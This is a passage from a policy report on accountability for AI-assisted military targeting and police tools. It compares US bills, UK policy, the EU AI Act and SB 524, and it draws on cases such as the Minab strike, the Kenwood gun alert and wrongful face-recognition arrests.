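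Both senators allow for defences against incoming missiles. Kelly's bill does not prohibit systems that intercept threats under human supervision. Schiff exempts some defensive systems from most requirements when there is no time to authorise each shot, but only if death or serious injury is not foreseeable. That condition matters because the Patriot, a weapon built to stop missiles, shot down aircraft in 2003 and killed three airmen.

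The House subcommittee text is the clearest about software that recommends targets, but much less definite about records. The Pentagon would have a year to write the rules and would not have to suspend any operation meanwhile. The text also calls for quick approval of software after a significant change. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the wider House committee version adds procedures to identify the commanders who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Another section would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents.

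The Senate committee's version is more detailed, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it does not directly address the power to waive Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether that power would survive. The bill also gives more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds.

Even a broad rule might have missed part of what went wrong at Minab, because the school's mistaken label did not come from an AI system. Records of "target selection data" would probably show the description that Maven received but might not include the analyst's 2019 remarks, which never reached the database. A rule that covers only AI could therefore produce a complete log of the software's recommendation that does not explain the error. Congress could avoid this by requiring a history of the information behind every proposed target, whether it came from a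 person, a database or an AI.

### Where the bills stood in November

The House passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A procedural motion to open debate on the Senate's own bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that the Senate had not taken up the bill since and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Kelly and Schiff's separate bills had gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

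The defence bill expires if Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, and Congress would then have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House committee, has promised more oversight of the Pentagon. Jack Reed, a sponsor of the proposal behind the Senate provisions, is in line to lead the Senate committee. A records rule may therefore have a better chance in 2027, although President Trump could veto it.

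### Britain's policy and international commitments

JSP 936, the AI policy that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across the ministry, from development to use, whether or not a program counts as a weapon. Teams must assess and document the ethical, legal and safety risks. The ministry's main organisations each appoint a senior officer for responsible AI.

JSP 936 avoids the main gap in Directive 3000.09, but the UK Ministry of Defence still checks its own compliance. The policy is internal, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. Documenting a system's risks does not guarantee a record of each strike. The European Union's AI Act carries legal penalties but excludes systems used only for military purposes.

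The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree that their own defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data and documentation behind military AI, and that states should train users to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. By the end of 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

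The declaration is not legally binding, and no outside inspector checks whether states follow it. It is useful mainly because it records what governments have agreed is good practice. A parliament or an ally can ask a state how it audits its targeting software and point to the state's own promise. If the state refuses to answer, the declaration provides no remedy.

In November 2026 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a binding agreement. For the conference, a group of experts had been working on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. An agreement with that scope would not cover a program such as Maven, which leaves the decision to attack to a person. Directive 3000.09 has the same weakness.

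That month Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. Neither government published a written agreement on military decisions, so it is unclear which decisions are included or what counts as involvement. People approved the Minab strike, so it would probably have satisfied such a promise.

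### Whether records deter mistakes and help people learn

Logging rules could plausibly make people check targets more carefully, provided there is a real chance that someone will read the record. A commander who has to give a reason for dismissing a warning may take another look at the target. But if investigators look only at strikes that cause a public scandal, most reviewers can safely assume that nobody will read their records.

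The argument that records help people learn has better support, since investigators learned from recordings what had gone wrong on the Vincennes and over Kunduz. But RAND found that the people involved in a strike rarely see the results of its investigation, so records alone are not enough for the next crew to learn from it. Kelly's bill addresses this by requiring the Pentagon to analyse incidents and pass on the lessons.

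Deterrence and learning can conflict. Staff will report more near misses if they do not fear punishment, but prosecutors and commanders need evidence to punish serious misconduct. Kelly wants to model the repository on aviation safety reporting and would protect operators who raise concerns. The US Air Force already separates the two purposes after plane crashes. Its safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, while a separate accident board collects evidence for public release and possible legal use. A force could do the same with targeting by protecting voluntary reports of near misses while keeping the automatic log available to investigators.

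### Secrecy, speed and enforcement

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep many targeting records secret, but members of Congress and inspectors with security clearance can read classified files. The defence committees already receive an unclassified notice under the law on waivers, and the Pentagon may add a classified annex. It could report to them on the quality of its targeting records in the same way.

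The need for speed is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. In a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". William Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but warned against unnecessarily restrictive controls.

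Software can automatically record its version, its inputs and the time of an approval without delaying anyone, but written reasons and extra approvals take time. A rule could require these automatic records for every strike and allow brief explanations in emergencies. For a planned attack on a building, taking an extra minute to explain why somebody dismissed a warning is a minor delay.

Self-policing is harder to fix. The officials who would approve systems, test them and certify compliance under the 2026 bills all work for the Pentagon. They have the necessary expertise and access, and the testing director is at least separate from the offices that build the systems. But the defence secretary can limit those officials' staff and influence. Reports to Congress help only if they are accurate, and Congress may not have enough technical staff with security clearances to check them.

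A legal duty does not guarantee compliance. The Pentagon let most of its civilian harm programme stop even though the law required the Civilian Protection Center to perform specific tasks.

US courts are reluctant to judge whether the military chose the right target. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The court held that the decision to attack was a political question, not one for judges. A service member can be tried for neglecting a duty, but that punishes an individual without requiring the Pentagon to build a better log.

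Congress has more power because it controls the money. In the 2026 defence act, it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of the boat strikes. It could likewise withhold part of Maven's funding until an inspector general had tested a random sample of strikes and found their targeting records complete. The Pentagon would then have a reason to keep good records before a scandal. The rule would need a time-limited exception for urgent operations.

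## Human checks and logs in police and security systems

Police and security staff also act on software that can be wrong, and the officers who respond may be armed. But people they wrongly stop or arrest can sue and demand records, which the families of people killed in foreign airstrikes can rarely do. Outsiders have therefore examined some wrongful stops and arrests in more detail than most strikes.

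### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. They had been eating crisps. Omnilert Gun Detect, a program that searches footage from the school's cameras for firearms, flagged something in Allen's hand as a gun. Less than 20 minutes later, police arrived and pointed guns at the four students, then handcuffed and searched them but found no weapon.

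The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert to school and police staff |
| 7.05–7.06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
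| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 p.m. | Dispatchers send officers |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff decide whether an alert is genuine, and only they notify the police. Principals and other staff receive the messages for information. According to the lawsuit, the company's monitoring team had looked at an image and approved the alert before it went out.

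The alert had a confidence rating of 90 per cent. But Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated the incident, found that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Anyone who read the rating as the chance that a student had a gun would have been badly misled.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, that it sends anything that could be a firearm to people to check, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It has also faced a lawsuit over a handgun that its cameras allegedly failed to detect. A student used the gun to kill another student at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection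 company*. Accepting many false alerts is defensible for a gun detector, provided that people catch them and nobody acts on an alert after it has been cancelled.

### Why police came after the cancellation

The safety staff at Kenwood caught the error 15 minutes before dispatchers sent anyone. The system then sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert, but the principal apparently missed it. According to the inspector general, the principal opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal tried to reach the safety staff, then contacted the school's police officer, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

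The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, instead accuses the principal of overriding the cancellation. Who was at fault depends partly on which account is true, but a log of sent messages cannot settle that because it does not show whether the principal read the notice.

Ten of the alert's 15 recipients worked for the police department, yet the cancellation did not stop the officers on their way to the school. They were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which made a rejected software alert sound like a new sighting. The lawsuit alleges that they had the picture of Allen but did not examine it before drawing their guns. Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* quotes Len Kamdang, another lawyer for the students, as saying that people had "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That may be true of the company's reviewers and the officers, but it fits the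 principal less well, since the principal studied the image and still thought it worth reporting.

Whether more reviewers make a process safer depends on whether action requires everyone's approval or only one person's. If two people must both approve a strike, either can stop a mistake. At Kenwood, any one recipient could restart a police response that three others had stopped. If each of 15 people independently had a 2 per cent chance of acting on a cancelled alert, there would be about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵) that at least one would do so. The inspector general sensibly recommended reviewing how many people receive the alerts.

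The inspector general also recommended training twice a year and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police partners in November 2025. It had earlier told investigators that administrators received training before the system went live, but investigators could not confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs.

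Training alone is a weak remedy when people can overlook a message. Engel puts false alerts in the county at 12 a day. At that rate, one slip in every 1,000 alerts would send police to a false alarm about four times a year. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes stronger safeguards in *Omnilert*. The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers. The designated reviewers would also have to agree before anyone overrode a cancellation.

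Armed forces need the same connection between a check and an order, which the analyst's remarks about the Minab site lacked. If a reviewer withdraws a target, the withdrawal must reach every copy of the strike list, including the one aboard the aircraft or ship.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects this finding. He also questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software cannot determine. The four students sued Omnilert, the county and several officials on 17 November 2026, and no court has ruled on their claims. Omnilert apologised to the students for what they had gone through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

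### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software turns a photograph into a set of measurements and searches a database for similar faces. It usually returns a ranked list of candidates, from which an analyst picks a lead. Leading programs do very well in laboratory tests with sharp, front-facing pictures, but a still from a shop camera may be dark or taken from above. Large databases also contain many lookalikes. If a program wrongly matches one innocent face in a million, a search of 10 million licence photographs will return about ten innocent people.

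In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches, and held him for about 30 hours. A search using a blurry image from the shop had returned an old licence photograph of Williams, ninth on the list of candidates. Police put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person picked out Williams.

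The line-up mostly repeated the software's evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the person in the video, so someone comparing him with that video was likely to see the resemblance too. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face-recognition search and a line-up shown to the victim. Nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

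In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it reviewed had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases contrary to the departments' own rules. The newspaper counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States and found that police could have ruled out most of those people with basic work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

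Eight known mistakes are few compared with the many searches that police run, and some of those searches have helped solve serious crimes. But the count omits mistakes that never came to light, such as when an innocent person pleads guilty or their lawyer never learns about the search.

### Rules on corroboration and disclosure

When Detroit officers arrested Woodruff, the city already treated a face recognition match as a lead rather than grounds for arrest. The line-up allowed the officers to satisfy that rule without finding anything new. In a settlement with Williams in June 2024, the city agreed to a stricter rule. Police may not arrest anyone based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Before holding a line-up, they need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which officers used face recognition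 to obtain an arrest warrant, and paid Williams $300,000.

The stricter rule requires a second source, such as a phone's location or a receipt, which could have shown that the match was wrong. The audit is just as useful because it covers cases where nobody complained.

In other places, police left the face recognition search out of the record. Randal Quran Reid spent nearly a week in a Georgia jail in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. To obtain the warrant, a detective told the judge that a "credible source" had identified Reid but didn't mention face recognition, so the judge had no reason to ask how good the match was.

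Maryland has limited both practices since October 2024. Under its law, a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that an arrest requires, and prosecutors must tell defendants which system and databases police used. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court reached a similar result without a special law when it ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software, including its error rates.

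### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act specifies in advance what many AI systems must record. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include many police tools and remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database.

| Article | Duty | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically. For biometric identification, the log must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result | Other high-risk systems have no fixed list of entries |
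| 19 and 26(6) | Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Other EU or national law may set a different period |
| 14 | People must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it | The measures depend on the risk and the setting |
| 14(5) | Nobody may act on a biometric identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it | EU or national law may waive this for police, migration, border or asylum work if it considers the rule disproportionate |
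| 26(10) | Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect need approval from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours, and must document each use in the police file | The first identification of a potential suspect, based on verifiable facts linked to the offence, needs no approval |

The rule on two-person confirmation is weakest for police, where it matters most, because a government can exempt its own forces. Even without an exemption, two people who compare the same blurry image with the same lookalike may both wrongly confirm the match. Article 26(10) adds a better safeguard by prohibiting police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on such a match alone.

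The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. The Kenwood students sued nearly 13 months after police searched them. Under that rule, the school could have deleted its logs by then, unless another law or an investigation required it to keep them. The Act might not require such logs for a gun detector at all, because it detects objects rather than faces and does not clearly fall under any use on the Act's high-risk list.

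None of these duties applies to police systems yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate final deadline, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore use an old system for years before the logging duties applied to it.

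The Act's exclusion for military AI also covers defence and national security. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the same face-recognition program would need logs when police use it but not when an army uses it for military purposes.

The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, describes what a system should be able to record and how to organise the entries. In 2025 it was still a draft, open to comments and votes from national standards bodies. Companies do not have to follow such standards, but if the EU adopts one, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. Legal 500 notes that late standards were one reason for the postponement, but the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

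### Draft One and California's SB 524

Draft One shows how a company can design its product not to keep a record. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, launched the tool in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a police report. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, did not keep the model's original draft. If a report wrongly stated that a suspect had made a threat, nobody could later tell whether the model had invented the threat or the officer had added it. An officer questioned in court could blame the software, and a defence lawyer would have no draft to check. The EFF quoted an Axon product manager as saying this was by design, because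 "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Axon argues that a human officer has to edit, review and approve every report, and so remains responsible for it. This is a serious defence, since the camera recording is also kept and a court can compare the report with it, and officers threw away rough drafts long before AI. But the recording cannot show what the officer changed in the model's draft. If the first drafts were kept, a police department could count how often officers sign them unaltered, or plant a known error in a training exercise and see who corrects it.

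An officer checking an AI-written report is much more likely to miss a remark attributed to the wrong person than an obvious error, such as one that appeared while police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software in late 2025. The report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up a Disney film playing in the background.

Axon chose not to keep the first drafts of police reports written with AI, but California now requires police departments to keep them for as long as they keep the reports. The law, SB 524, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It also requires departments to record who used the program and which footage went into it. The report must name the program and disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct.

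The law only requires departments to keep the first draft, so the record will not always show intermediate changes to the text. A signature also cannot prove that the officer read the text carefully. But if a department's tool discards the first draft, the department must by law save it some other way. Defence lawyers can therefore ask for the first draft, knowing that it should exist.

### Who reads police records

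A person accused of a crime has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the case file. In the United States, prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defence, and a judge can exclude evidence or dismiss a case. People wrongly arrested by police can sue and question officers under oath. Nobody with a similar motive gets to check the file in a post-strike review, because a strike leads to no trial of its target, survivors have no right to the file, and the armed force usually chooses what to publish.

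Maryland's inspector general for education reported on the Kenwood incident about a month after it happened. The lawsuit has since brought out text messages in which, according to the complaint, the principal and the school's police officer joked about the false alarm. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon has still not published its investigation, though Kenwood was a far simpler case and involved no military secrets.

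Regulators and auditors can also look beyond individual complaints. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission obtained a five-year ban on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition for surveillance. The commission alleged that staff had followed, searched or called the police on customers whom the software had wrongly flagged as shoplifters, and that the company had no procedure for tracking how often the alerts were false.

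Chicago's inspector general studied ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that alerts the police. Of 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, 9.1 per cent led officers to record evidence of a gun crime. The company objected that the other alerts were not all false, because real gunshots often leave no evidence. The inspector general could start from the full set of alerts, whereas reviews of airstrikes usually start from reports of harm.

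Police oversight also has large gaps. More than nine in ten US criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so courts seldom test how police identified a suspect. Francisco Arteaga, who won the New Jersey ruling on disclosure, later pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail, so no jury considered the face recognition match. In 2024 The Washington Post found that officers often concealed their use of face recognition, writing for example that they had identified someone "through investigative means".

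When police search someone and let them go, there is usually no criminal case. The Kenwood students had to find lawyers and file their own lawsuit. If they win damages, the county may pay most of them, which would give the officials involved less reason to change than a personal penalty would.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to letting a similar reader see military records, but US criminal courts already have ways to handle it. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence, and lawyers with security clearance can often see the original. An armed force could have a cleared lawyer from outside the chain of command read the file on a disputed strike and argue that the dead person was a civilian.
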